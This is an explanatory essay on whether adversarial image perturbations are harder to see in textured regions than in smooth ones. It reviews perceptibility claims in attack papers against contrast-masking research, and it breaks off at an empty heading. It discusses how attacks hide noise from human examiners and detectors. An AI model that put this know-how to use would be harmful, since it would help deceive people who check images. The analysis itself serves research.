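# Why people notice adversarial noise more in smooth image areas

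## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An adversarial perturbation, or adversarial noise, is a change to an image's pixel values computed to make a model give a wrong output. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an image a label such as "ship" or "dog". It mislabels the altered image, often with high confidence, while a person who compares the image with the original may see no difference. Papers on designing such noise often say that people notice it most in smooth regions, such as clear sky or a plain wall, and least in textured regions, such as gravel or foliage. Some attacks therefore put their noise in textured regions. Research in vision science supports the idea, but the usual wording combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

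### How attackers limit the noise

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how a change too small to see can alter a classifier's answer. A linear model multiplies each of an image's n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. No value changes by more than ε, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the small changes all increase the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. In their demonstration, changing each value by about one grey level changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a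 photograph.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attack may change any value in an image. Most digital images store each value in 8 bits, as a grey level from 0 to 255, so researchers often give the budget in grey levels out of 255. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can raise or lower any value by up to 8 levels.

More generally, attackers limit an Lp norm, a single number for the size of the whole perturbation. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the three common ones: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. None of them depends on where the changed pixels are. Suppose an attacker adds 8 grey levels to 100 pixels of a black-and-white photograph. L0 is 100, L2 is 80 and L∞ is 8, whether the pixels are in the sky or in a gravel path. If viewers notice the change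 in the sky but not in the gravel, all three norms are poor guides to visibility.

Goodfellow and colleagues based the early case for an L∞ limit on the precision of the data, and eyesight had little to do with it. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to a change that small. Later attacks kept the limit and added a second purpose. Dutta and Zhang (2025) observe in *IAP* that most of them use an Lp limit to keep the noise imperceptible to people.

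### What visibility is worth to each side

An attacker has reason to care how visible the noise is whenever a person may look at the image. Dutta and Zhang work on adversarial patches, which confine the noise to one block of the image and traditionally put no limit on its strength. Such patches look out of place, which makes human examiners suspicious and lets automatic defences locate them, so a patch that blends in can get past both.

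Human checks can catch only the attacks that people can see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a trial in which people tried to detect attacks of several strengths. They did poorly at small perturbation budgets and far better at 8/255. The paper concludes that weaker attacks are more dangerous where human operators work alongside the model, because an operator who can see the noise can usually identify why the model failed. That seems right when someone is looking at the images, but many systems process images with no person involved.

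Defences that make a model harder to fool force attackers to use stronger noise, which leaves visible artifacts. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by hiding the noise in regions of high complexity. Even if an ordinary viewer misses the noise, a defender could detect it by magnifying a suspected perturbation until it shows. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) considers this test, which assumes that natural images are locally smooth, so that magnified noise stands out from the original content.

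The problem persists in models newer than the classifiers of 2014. *SmoothShift* (2026) examines attacks on large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and shows clean and adversarial images that look alike. The model's representations of the two images increasingly diverge through successive layers of the vision encoder and remain different in the language model.

### The claim and its sources

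Later attack papers tend to take the claim from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*. Luo and colleagues objected that Lp norms treat all pixels as equally important to human eyes, and wrote that "people are more sensitive to perturbations of pixels in low variance regions". Variance here is how much the pixel values in a small neighbourhood differ from one another. They gave the example of a uniform background, where they said people detect noise more easily than among "mussy" (untidy) objects.

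The paper's two versions cite different sources for this sentence. The preprint cites Legge and Foley (1980), *Contrast masking in human vision*. The version that Luo and colleagues published in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, cites Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model*. Later, both versions cite both works, along with Lin, Dong and Xue (2005), *Visual distortion gauge based on discrimination of noticeable contrast changes*, and call the common idea "contrast masking theory".

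None of the three cited works tested adversarial noise, because they all predate the first adversarial attack on neural networks, which Luo and colleagues date to 2013. The three works also differ in content more than their shared citation suggests.

Legge and Foley measured detection thresholds for gratings, which are patterns of soft-edged stripes on a screen. A detection threshold is the smallest signal that an observer detects at a fixed rate of correct answers, 79 per cent in their procedure. They expressed the signal as contrast, the size of a luminance variation relative to the mean luminance around it, and described each grating by its spatial frequency, which is how fine the pattern is in cycles per degree of visual angle. Contrast masking is the rise in the threshold for one pattern when another pattern is present in the same place. Their experiment is good evidence of this masking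 for stripes on a screen and three practised observers.

The 2010 work comes from image engineering and concerns the just noticeable difference, or JND. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images*, define this as the largest change in pixel intensity that typical human vision cannot perceive. A JND map is a model's estimate of this quantity for every pixel of an image. In 2010, Liu and colleagues proposed a model for producing such maps because they thought existing models failed to distinguish masking by edges from masking by texture. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010) explained in a companion paper, *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference (JND) estimation with image decomposition*, that the distinction matters because people notice distortions more easily on edges than on texture. Lin and colleagues had also treated edges separately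 in 2005, in a method for judging how much each pixel difference affects perceived image quality. So two of the three sources for the claim about variance separate edges from texture, a distinction that variance does not capture.

To demonstrate the effect, Luo and colleagues changed ten pixels by the same amount in two copies of a photograph, on a messy desk in one and on a black bag on the floor in the other. The change is hard to find on the desk but not on the bag. The illustration is fair, but it uses only one photograph, and the figure marks the altered area with a red box. The smooth region is also an object, whereas the example in their introduction was a background.

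Later attack papers treated the claim as more established, though they cited the same source for it. In 2020 Liu and colleagues, who designed the GreedyFool attack, attributed it to "texture masking theory" and cited only Luo and colleagues. They added their own picture, which shows a change of 100 grey levels in a 3 by 3 window, once in a smooth region and once in texture. In 2025 Dutta and Zhang wrote that "studies have shown" noise to be less noticeable in high-variance areas, again citing only Luo and colleagues. They cite Liu and colleagues' 2010 model for the related point that texture hides changes better than edges do. The references for the variance claim lead back to a black bag, some striped gratings and two engineering methods. The claim may still be true, but its repetition in attack papers adds very little to the evidence for it.

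### Local standard deviation in three small patches

To use the claim, an attacker needs a number for how smooth a region is. Luo and colleagues chose the local standard deviation, which measures how much pixel values vary within a small window. Its square is the local variance. For a window of n by n pixels with mean value μ, the formula is

SD = √( Σ(x − μ)² / n² ),

where the sum runs over every pixel value x in the window. With n = 3 the window holds a pixel and its eight neighbours. Three patches of that size show what the number registers.

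| Patch | Pixel values, row by row | Mean | Local standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-flat | 128 128 128 / 128 129 128 / 128 128 128 | 128.1 | 0.31 |
| Edge | 100 150 150 / 100 150 150 / 100 150 150 | 133.3 | 23.6 |
| Shuffled | 150 100 150 / 150 150 100 / 100 150 150 | 133.3 | 23.6 |

In the near-flat patch, eight pixels lie 0.11 below the mean and one lies 0.89 above it. The squared differences add up to 0.89, and dividing by nine and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.31. In the edge patch, three pixels lie 33.3 below the mean and six lie 16.7 above it. The squares add up to 5,000, and the same steps give about 23.6. The shuffled patch holds the same nine values in a different order, so its standard deviation is the same.

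Luo and colleagues turned this number into a sensitivity weight, the factor by which an attack multiplies a pixel's change to estimate how visible it is. Their weight is simply 1/SD. That comes to about 3.2 for the near-flat patch and 0.042 for the other two, a ratio of 75. By this measure, then, a change of one grey level in the near-flat patch is as visible as a change of 75 levels in the edge patch, which is more than the whole 50-level step that makes the edge. Neither version of the paper reports a test of that exchange rate on observers. (If all nine pixels had the value 128, the standard deviation would be zero and the weight would have no value at all. Dutta and Zhang add a small constant to the denominator to avoid this.)

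The edge patch and the shuffled patch are the more informative pair. They have the same local standard deviation, even though one is a clean vertical boundary and the other is disordered. In *Pattern Masking Estimation in Image with Structural Uncertainty*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2013) wrote that masking functions based mainly on luminance contrast set the visibility threshold too high at edges and too low in texture. Their explanation was that human vision is sensitive to regions with regular structure and insensitive to disorderly ones. If they are right, noise that is invisible in the shuffled patch could be easy to see along the edge.

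### Four statements inside the claim

**People can detect fainter signals on a uniform background than on a patterned one.** This is the core of contrast masking. Laboratory experiments can test it cleanly because the experimenter controls both the signal and the background. They don't establish how far the result applies to photographs, where many patterns overlap, or to adversarial noise, which differs from the stripes used as laboratory signals. Evidence on these questions comes from detection thresholds measured in photographs and from tests with adversarial images.

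**Local variance predicts the threshold.** This is a much stronger claim, and it can be false even if masking is real. Testing it requires measuring thresholds at many places in many images and comparing them with the local standard deviation at each place. Models that produce JND maps are also relevant, since their designers had to decide what to measure besides variance. The edge and shuffled patches illustrate one way the claim can fail, and brightness is another. Adding 100 to every value in the edge patch leaves its standard deviation at 23.6 but raises its mean from 133 to 233, so the variation becomes smaller relative to the mean. Legge and Foley's results concern contrast, which is also relative to the mean, whereas the sensitivity weight uses raw pixel differences.

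**Backgrounds are smooth.** This claim can be tested without human observers, by comparing local standard deviation inside and outside the objects in a set of images where the objects have been outlined. Luo and colleagues did not do this, but they did compare two standard datasets in words. They said that MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has large uniform backgrounds, while backgrounds take up only small regions in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The claim is plainly true of the digits, but for photographs in general it depends on the subject. A white plate on a patterned tablecloth, for example, is a smooth object against a textured background. Avoiding the background would put the noise on the plate, while avoiding low-variance areas would put it on the tablecloth.

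**People look at backgrounds.** A threshold describes what an observer can detect when attending to the right place. Legge and Foley's observers had a fixation mark at the centre of the pattern and tones to tell them when to look, but somebody glancing at a photograph has no such help. Luo and colleagues nonetheless describe their sensitivity weight as the "attention" that a unit of noise will draw, which a threshold can't establish. Eye-movement recordings would help test whether people look at backgrounds, as would studies in which people judge adversarial images without knowing where the noise is. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Dutta and Zhang remark that the regions a classifier relies on most tend to be ones to which people are also highly sensitive. In a photograph of a dog, those regions are more likely to be on the dog than in the sky behind it.

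## Laboratory thresholds for simple patterns

Vision scientists have long tested whether people detect fainter signals on a uniform background than on a patterned one. In the experiment that attack papers cite, Legge and Foley varied both the strength and the coarseness of the background pattern. Their results support the claim that faint signals are easier to detect on uniform backgrounds, but also give reason to doubt that variance alone predicts what a background will hide.

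### Detecting one grating on top of another

Legge and Foley's observers looked for a vertical grating of 2 cycles per degree, the signal, on a screen 114 cm away. At that distance each cycle (one light stripe and one dark) is about a centimetre wide. A second vertical grating, the mask, covered the same area. The luminance of a grating at horizontal position x is

L(x) = L₀(1 + C cos 2πfx),

where L₀ is the mean luminance, f is the spatial frequency and C is the contrast. The screen's mean luminance was 200 candelas per square metre, so at a contrast of 0.3 per cent the brightest part of a stripe exceeds the mean by only 0.6.

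The procedure was two-alternative forced choice. Each trial had two exposures of 200 milliseconds, 750 milliseconds apart. The mask appeared in both exposures and the signal in only one, and the observer pressed a key to indicate which exposure contained the signal. Observers had to choose even if they were reluctant to report a faint pattern, and pure guessing would be right half the time. A computer lowered the signal's contrast after three correct choices and raised it after one wrong choice, so the contrast stayed near the observer's threshold.

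Each mask had one of seven spatial frequencies: 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 or 4.0 cycles per degree. This range runs from half the signal's frequency to double it, or one octave either side. Each mask appeared at eleven contrasts from 0.05 to 51.2 per cent, each double the last. Legge and Foley ran the experiment with gratings 6 degrees wide and again with strips 0.75 degrees wide.

With no mask, the three observers' thresholds were 0.28, 0.28 and 0.31 per cent for the wide grating, and all close to 0.5 per cent for the narrow strip. Legge and Foley found no systematic differences between the observers in the masked conditions either, though one observer did not have time to complete every condition. With only three observers, this agreement is a poor guide to how much the general public varies.

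### How quickly the threshold rises

For wide gratings and mask contrasts of 3.2 per cent and above, the threshold grew as a power of the mask's contrast. The exponent ranged from 0.525 to 0.711 across the seven mask frequencies, with no clear trend, so Legge and Foley used the mean, 0.62, for all of them:

threshold = (k × mask contrast)^0.62.

The factor k depends on the mask's frequency and measures how strongly the mask interferes with the signal. The formula uses contrasts expressed as fractions. For a mask of the same frequency as the signal, k is 0.0152. At a mask contrast of 51.2 per cent, k times the contrast is 0.0152 × 0.512 = 0.00778, and raising this to the power 0.62 gives 0.049, a threshold of 4.9 per cent. Legge and Foley observed a threshold of about 4.5 per cent in this condition, slightly below the formula's result.

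The strongest mask raised the threshold to roughly 16 times its unmasked level. For stripes on a screen, this confirms the core of the claim that patterns are easier to see on uniform backgrounds.

The threshold rises more slowly than the mask's contrast, however. When mask contrast increases sixteenfold, from 3.2 to 51.2 per cent, the threshold in Legge and Foley's formula rises less than sixfold, from 0.9 to 4.9 per cent. Luo and colleagues' sensitivity weight, 1/SD, implies that a background with 16 times the contrast can hide 16 times the change, because a grating's standard deviation is proportional to its contrast. By the formula, the weight overstates this increase nearly threefold.

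Legge (1981), in *A Power Law for Contrast Discrimination*, repeated the same-frequency case with two observers who did not know the details of the experiment. He found exponents of 0.59 at 2 cycles per degree and 0.68 at 8. Under Weber's law, the threshold is proportional to the background contrast and the exponent is 1, which none of his conditions produced. Some other researchers had found Weber's law for gratings, mostly at 10 cycles per degree or finer. The proportional rule behind the sensitivity weight may therefore be less wrong for fine patterns than for coarse ones, though the earlier results he reviewed disagree considerably.

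### Similar patterns mask each other most

The formula also shows how much depends on the mask's frequency. These are the thresholds it gives for the 2-cycle signal, using the values of k that Legge and Foley fitted to the wide gratings:

| Mask frequency (cycles per degree) | k | Threshold at 3.2% mask contrast | At 12.8% | At 51.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0025 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.4 | 0.0059 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
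| 1.7 | 0.0072 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0152 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 2.4 | 0.0093 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 2.8 | 0.0089 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 4.0 | 0.0050 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A mask at half the signal's frequency hides the signal far less than a mask at the same frequency. At 51.2 per cent contrast, it gives a threshold of 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the same-frequency mask. At 3.2 per cent contrast, the lower-frequency mask barely raises the threshold. A 1-cycle mask needs about six times the contrast of a 2-cycle mask to have the same effect.

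Yet a 1-cycle and a 2-cycle grating of equal contrast have the same variance over any whole number of cycles, so variance measured over a large area would predict that they mask equally well. Using a very small window is no more accurate. Within three pixels, a grating's standard deviation depends on how steeply its luminance changes, so on an ordinary screen it is about twice as high for a 4-cycle grating as for a 2-cycle grating of the same contrast. But the 4-cycle grating masks this signal less, giving a threshold of 2.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the 2-cycle grating.

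Among masks of one frequency, a higher variance means a higher threshold, but variance doesn't measure how well the background matches the signal. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) includes masking among ten basic properties of human vision used to check whether neural networks see as people do. It lists the effects of a background's energy, frequency and orientation as three separate properties, and local variance measures only the energy.

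### Why weak masks help and strong masks hide

A mask of very low contrast made the signal easier to detect. With a same-frequency mask of 0.4 per cent, the threshold for the wide grating was near 0.12 per cent, about two and a half times lower than with no mask. As mask contrast increases, the threshold first falls and then rises, and vision scientists call this curve a dipper function. The shape is common. *What Is the Primary Cause of Individual Differences in Contrast Sensitivity?* pools 63 such curves from 18 studies.

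People can detect a fainter signal on a background that already contains a very faint, similar pattern than on a perfectly uniform one, but only under narrow conditions. With wide gratings, most of the benefit disappeared when the mask's frequency differed from the signal's by half an octave, and masks with a contrast of only a few per cent raised the threshold. The effect matters little to an attacker unless the noise happens to match a very faint pattern already in the image.

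Legge and Foley explained the dip and the climb with a single curve. In their model, the signal reaches a filter, a detector that responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies at one place in the image. The filter's output r then passes through the function

F(r) = 45 r^2.4 / (r² + 0.0075²),

and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the result. For a 2-cycle grating centred on the filter, r is simply the contrast as a fraction. The observer compares the two exposures and chooses the one with the larger response. A signal of 0.3 per cent changes the response by very different amounts on different masks:

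| Mask contrast | Response to mask alone | Response to mask plus 0.3% signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 51.2% | 34.4 | 34.5 | 0.08 |

At low contrasts the curve gets steeper as contrast rises, so the weak mask moves the filter to a steeper part of the curve, where the same signal produces three times the difference. At high contrasts the curve flattens, and the difference shrinks to 0.08. That is far too small to stand out from noise of size 1, so the observer needs a much stronger signal to tell the exposures apart.

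The flattening also explains the exponent. For strong inputs, F is close to 45 r^0.4, and the slope of that curve is inversely proportional to r^0.6. The signal needed for a fixed difference in response therefore grows as the mask's contrast to the power 0.6, close to the measured 0.62. Legge and Foley chose the constants to fit their data, so the agreement is not an independent test, but it shows that one simple mechanism can produce both effects.

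### Division by the activity of other filters

In that model, a mask interferes only by exciting the filter that detects the signal. Experiments Foley published in 1994 showed that this does not fully explain masking. Watson and Solomon describe the experiments and fit a more general model to the results in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking* (1997). The target was a Gabor patch, a small grating that fades out towards its edges, at 2 cycles per degree. The masks were gratings of the same frequency at five orientations, from parallel to perpendicular to the target, with contrasts from about 0.5 to 32 per cent.

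Weak masks helped detection when their orientation was similar to the target's. Strong masks hindered it at every orientation, though less as the angle between mask and target grew. A filter that responds to vertical stripes responds very little to horizontal ones, so a horizontal mask could hardly push it onto the flat part of its response curve, and something else had to reduce its response.

The usual explanation is contrast gain control, or divisive normalization. Watson and Solomon's version works in four steps.

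1. A bank of filters analyses the image. Each filter responds to a limited range of frequencies and orientations at one place. From masking data, Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) estimated that central vision has six classes of frequency filter, with ranges from 2.5 octaves wide at low frequencies to 1.25 at high ones.
2. The model raises each filter's output E to a power p. For Foley's two observers the best value was about 2.3, so strong outputs grow much faster than weak ones.
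3. It divides the result by the pooled activity of neighbouring filters, which includes the filter's own. In simplified form, response = E^p / (b^q + pooled E^q). The exponent q is 2, and the constant b sets the contrast at which the division starts to matter.
4. It compares the responses to two images, filter by filter, and combines the differences into one number. If that number exceeds 1, the model predicts that an observer can tell the images apart.

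A horizontal mask adds almost nothing to the vertical filter's numerator, but it adds to the pool in the denominator. If the denominator quadruples, the filter's response to the same vertical target falls to a quarter. A parallel mask increases both the numerator and the denominator, and at high contrast the response grows roughly as contrast to the power p − q, or 0.3. By the same reasoning as before, the threshold then rises with an exponent of about 0.7.

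The model's typical error was 1.67 decibels for one observer and 2.0 for the other, while the observers differed by 2.14. That is a good fit, especially since Watson and Solomon adjusted nine parameters to match 88 thresholds for each person. The fitted pool covered almost all orientations. But the displays lasted only 33 milliseconds, and Watson and Solomon note that Foley later found less masking across orientations at 100 milliseconds. Someone inspecting a still image looks for longer, so such a broad pool may not apply.

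Gain control could help explain why engineers such as Liu and colleagues treat edges and texture differently. A straight edge has one orientation and best masks the noise components that share it. Gravel or foliage contains many orientations, so it would mask more of the noise. This is an inference from experiments with gratings, which can't confirm it on their own.

### The size of the pool

The size of the pool matters to an attacker. A wide pool might let surrounding texture hide some noise in a smooth patch, whereas a very small one would not. Watson and Solomon's fits suggested a small pool, but Foley had not designed his experiments to measure its size.

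In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026) had seven observers detect a small grating patch at the centre of a mask with the same frequency, orientation and phase. The mask had a contrast of 15 or 40 per cent and came in eight sizes. They tested gratings of 1, 2 and 4 cycles per degree, both where the observers were looking and 5 and 10 degrees away.

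Thresholds away from the point of gaze rose as the mask grew and then levelled off, as expected from a pool of limited size. The best-fitting pool was a Gaussian (a bell-shaped weighting declining with distance) with a standard deviation of 0.65 cycles of the grating. That is 0.65 degrees at 1 cycle per degree, about 0.33 at 2 and 0.16 at 4. The pool's size did not depend noticeably on the mask's contrast or on whether the patch was 5 or 10 degrees from the point of gaze.

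The window that predicts masking in peripheral vision should therefore change with the coarseness of the noise. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, 0.16 degrees is about 10 pixels and 0.65 degrees is 39. Luo and colleagues used a window of 3 by 3 pixels, which is much smaller than either.

At the point of gaze, by contrast, the mask's size had almost no effect on the threshold, and Hassan and colleagues could not explain why. Masking still occurred there, since raising the mask's contrast from 15 to 40 per cent multiplied thresholds by 1.4. (Legge and Foley's exponent would predict about 1.8, though their gratings were much larger.) One possible explanation is that the pool in central vision is so small that the target already covers it. Another is that neurons there may differ in the frequencies they respond to. The procedure also differed, with successive displays in central vision and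 side-by-side displays elsewhere, but this is an unlikely cause because successive displays still produced higher thresholds with a larger mask in a short control test on one of the researchers.

If the result for central vision holds for finer patterns, texture beside a smooth patch does not hide noise in the patch when someone looks straight at it. In peripheral vision, the texture may hide the noise slightly if it is within a cycle or two of the noise.

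### Thresholds on a plain background

The visibility of a pattern on a uniform background also depends on the pattern and the light. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, so Legge and Foley's unmasked thresholds correspond to sensitivities between about 320 and 360. The contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity changes with spatial frequency and other conditions. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one such function, which covers frequency, size, brightness, colour, flicker and distance from the point of gaze.

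People are most sensitive to still patterns of light and dark at intermediate frequencies, and less sensitive to coarser or finer ones. The sensitivities that Watson and Solomon cite for small patches peak near 1 cycle per degree. Sensitivity also increases with the pattern's area, up to a limit, which fits the higher thresholds that Legge and Foley found for narrow strips.

Pixel noise can be much finer than a laboratory grating. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, a grating of 2 cycles per degree has stripes 15 pixels wide. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, near the upper end of what most of the combined studies tested, and people need far more contrast to see a pattern at that frequency. If the viewer halves the distance to the screen or doubles the magnification, the frequency drops to 15 cycles per degree and the noise becomes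 easier to see. The image file has not changed, so neither an Lp norm nor a local standard deviation can capture the difference.

A fixed change in luminance is easier to see on a darker background. In bright light, contrast sensitivity stays roughly constant, so the smallest visible luminance change is proportional to the background luminance. In dim light, sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the light reaching the retina, so the smallest visible change is proportional to the square root of the background luminance. Most screens partly offset this effect, because one grey level produces a smaller luminance step in dark areas than in bright ones. Ashraf and colleagues also report that dimming the light reduces sensitivity to fine patterns more than to coarse ones, and that sensitivity starts to fall again above 1,000 candelas per square metre, mainly for coarse patterns.

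A smooth sky and a smooth shadow can differ in how well they hide the same noise, even though local standard deviation is close to zero in both.

### From gratings to pixel noise

Adversarial noise is usually broadband, meaning it contains many frequencies and orientations. In principle it is a sum of gratings, and each filter in the visual system responds to only some of them. A background hides the noise only if it masks every component that would otherwise be visible. A coarse, blurry texture could have high variance over a large area and still leave fine noise visible, because the texture's energy is at lower frequencies than the noise. Gravel should hide the noise better because it has detail at many scales.

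Thresholds for single gratings don't show how the components of noise combine. One model, by Watson and Solomon, raises each difference in filter response to a power of about 5, adds the results and takes the corresponding root. Large differences dominate the sum, but small ones matter if there are enough. If the exponent is exactly 5, it would take 32 differences, each half the size needed for detection, to reach the threshold. Noise can therefore be visible even when none of its components would be visible alone.

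A second difficulty is that natural texture is much less regular than a grating. Legge reports that when people look for a grating in random visual noise, the threshold does rise in proportion to the noise's root-mean-square contrast, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean luminance. This is much closer to the rule Luo and colleagues adopted. Watson and Solomon explain that random masks are usually thought to hide a target by making the observer's evidence more variable, which is a separate process from gain control, and that many situations probably involve both. The sensitivity weight, once corrected for brightness, may be a fair approximation if texture acts mainly like random noise, but it exaggerates how much a busy region will hide if texture acts more like a grating. Determining which is closer requires thresholds measured against natural backgrounds.

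The observer's task differs too. Legge and Foley's observers knew exactly what the signal looked like and heard a tone after every correct answer. People who don't know what to look for will usually need a stronger signal. Legge's later experiment shows roughly how much the method matters. Before the forced-choice trials, his observers turned a knob until the grating was visible by a deliberately cautious standard. With briefly flashed backgrounds, their settings were nearly twice the forced-choice thresholds at 2 cycles per degree, and about two and a half to three times as high at 8. On the other hand, a suspicious examiner can enlarge an image and study it for minutes, while Legge and Foley's observers had two glimpses of a fifth of a second each.

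In a forced-choice masking experiment, the observer can also compare two displays, one with the mask and the signal and one with the mask alone. Watson and Solomon's model subtracts the responses to the two displays, which they admit assumes that the observer has "a photographic memory" for both. They add that the model predicts only whether people can tell two images apart, not what either one looks like. A person checking for adversarial noise often has only the altered image. Noise in a clear sky may look wrong even without the original, but in a picture of gravel a viewer could see every speck of noise and mistake it for part of the texture.

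## Thresholds measured in photographs

To study masking against natural backgrounds, vision scientists and image engineers have added test patterns to photographs and measured how strong the patterns must be before people detect them. The experiments consistently show that people need a stronger pattern in busy areas than in plain ones, but the results vary on how well contrast, or any other simple measure, predicts the threshold at a particular spot. Much of this variation comes from differences in the patterns added and in what observers could compare them with.

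### Random noise in photographs

Winkler and Süsstrunk's experiment in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images* (2004) is the closest of these to adversarial noise because it used noise itself as the signal. They added the noise to greyscale photographs of flat areas, complex textures, strong contours and faces, and to a uniform grey image. Some of the noise was white, meaning it contained all spatial frequencies equally. The rest lay in a band of 5 to 10 or 10 to 20 cycles per degree. All of it was strongest at the centre of the image and faded out gradually.

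Thirteen observers took part, though not all of them saw every image. On each trial they saw the same image with and without noise, and either picked the noisy copy or answered "don't know". The original also stayed on the screen, and there was no time limit. These conditions favor detection and are close to those of an examiner who suspects an image and can compare it with the original.

The uniform grey image always had the lowest threshold. A faint mask can make a grating easier to see, but weak detail in the photographs never did the same for noise. Winkler and Süsstrunk thought their photographs might all have had too much detail to show the effect.

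Observers said they looked for the spots where the noise was easiest to find. The thresholds support this. When Winkler and Süsstrunk doubled the width of the noisy area, observers needed more total noise energy to detect it, which means that much of the added noise did not help them. The researchers then slid a small window over the central part of each image and recorded the lowest local standard deviation. For white noise, the logarithm of this number had a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of the threshold, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The energy of the whole image did not predict the threshold.

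This result supports using local standard deviation, but it applies to the smoothest spot that the noise covers. If an attack spreads noise evenly over a photograph of a gravel path under a clear sky, people will probably notice it in the sky, where the gravel doesn't hide it. Correlations were highest for windows of at least 9 by 9 pixels (about 0.3 degrees wide on the observers' screen), larger than Luo and colleagues' 3 by 3 pixels.

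The slopes of the fitted lines show how much extra noise a busier region can hide. A slope of 1 would mean that the threshold is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the assumption behind the sensitivity weight. The last column shows how much the threshold would rise, given each slope, if the standard deviation increased sixteenfold.

| Noise | Correlation | Slope | Rise in threshold |
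|---|---|---|---|
| White, narrow area | 0.95 | 0.74 | 7.8 times |
| White, wide area | 0.93 | 0.67 | 6.4 times |
| 5 to 10 cycles per degree | 0.86 | 0.69 | 6.8 times |
| 10 to 20 cycles per degree | 0.87 | 0.46 | 3.6 times |

The sensitivity weight implies a rise of 16 times in every row. It exaggerates what texture will hide by a factor of about two for white noise and more than four for the finest noise. The finest noise matters most to an attacker who changes pixels independently of their neighbours. (For the two bands, Winkler and Süsstrunk filtered the image in the same way as the noise before they measured its standard deviation, which an attack that uses raw pixel values does not do.)

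They devised this measure after hearing how observers did the task, and chose the window size that best fitted the thresholds, so 0.95 probably overstates how well the measure would predict thresholds for new images. Few of their images masked the noise strongly, and those few could have a large effect on the slopes.

### Patches sorted by luminance, contrast and similarity

In ordinary photographs, patches that differ in contrast usually differ in other ways too. Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017), in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, dealt with this by cutting 1,204 greyscale photographs into millions of patches, each 0.8 degrees wide, and sorting them by mean luminance, root-mean-square contrast and similarity to the target. The similarity measure compares how much energy the patch and the target have at each frequency and orientation,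 regardless of where the light and dark stripes fall. Dividing each property into ten levels gave 1,000 bins, most of which held hundreds of patches.

The target was either a small grating of 4 cycles per degree or a plaid made from two crossed gratings. On each trial, a patch from the chosen bin appeared for a quarter of a second with its surroundings in the photograph. The patch contained the target on half of the trials, and three observers reported whether it was present. No patch appeared twice, so they could never compare the same background with and without the target. The threshold was the target amplitude at which they answered correctly 69 per cent of the time.

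Thresholds rose roughly linearly with each property while the other two stayed at their median values. To explain this, Sebastian and colleagues calculated how well a very simple detector would perform. It multiplies each image pixel by the matching pixel of a target-shaped template and adds up the products. The template is scaled so that a target of amplitude *a* raises the total by exactly *a*.

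Even without a target, the total varies from patch to patch, because some patches happen to resemble the template. In almost every bin these totals follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ. Adding the target moves the curve up by *a*, so the detector does best if it answers "present" whenever the total exceeds *a*/2. When *a* equals σ, that cut-off is half a standard deviation from the centre of each curve, and the detector is right 69 per cent of the time. Its threshold is therefore σ, because the more the totals vary by chance, the stronger the target must be for the detector to reach that level of accuracy.

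Calculating σ requires only photographs, not observers. Sebastian and colleagues did this for all 1,000 bins with each target and found that one formula accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation:

σ = k₀(L + k_L)(C + k_C)(S + k_S).

L, C and S are the luminance, contrast and similarity of the bin. The fitted constants are k₀ = 1.38, k_L = 0, k_C = −0.0154 and k_S = −0.0712. People needed targets about 2.8 times as strong as the detector did, but their thresholds varied across conditions in nearly the same way as the detector's, with a correlation of 0.98.

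The formula fails for very smooth patches. Because k_C is negative, σ reaches zero at a contrast of 1.5 per cent and is negative below that. Sebastian and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would be almost perfect on a background with no contrast, whereas people are not, and say a workable model would need a fixed amount of added neural noise. Their bins covered contrasts from 5 to 32 per cent, and a clear sky can have less contrast than that. The experiment is therefore good evidence for how thresholds rise from slight to strong texture. For uniform regions, Winkler and Süsstrunk's grey image and the unmasked gratings are better evidence.

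The formula removes one objection to the sensitivity weight. Because C is measured relative to the mean luminance L, L × C is the standard deviation of luminance. If the threshold is proportional to L × C, an attacker who measures raw variation has already accounted for the patch's brightness. This is only approximately true, and only when comparing patches that are equally similar to the noise.

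### Thresholds with and without a comparison image

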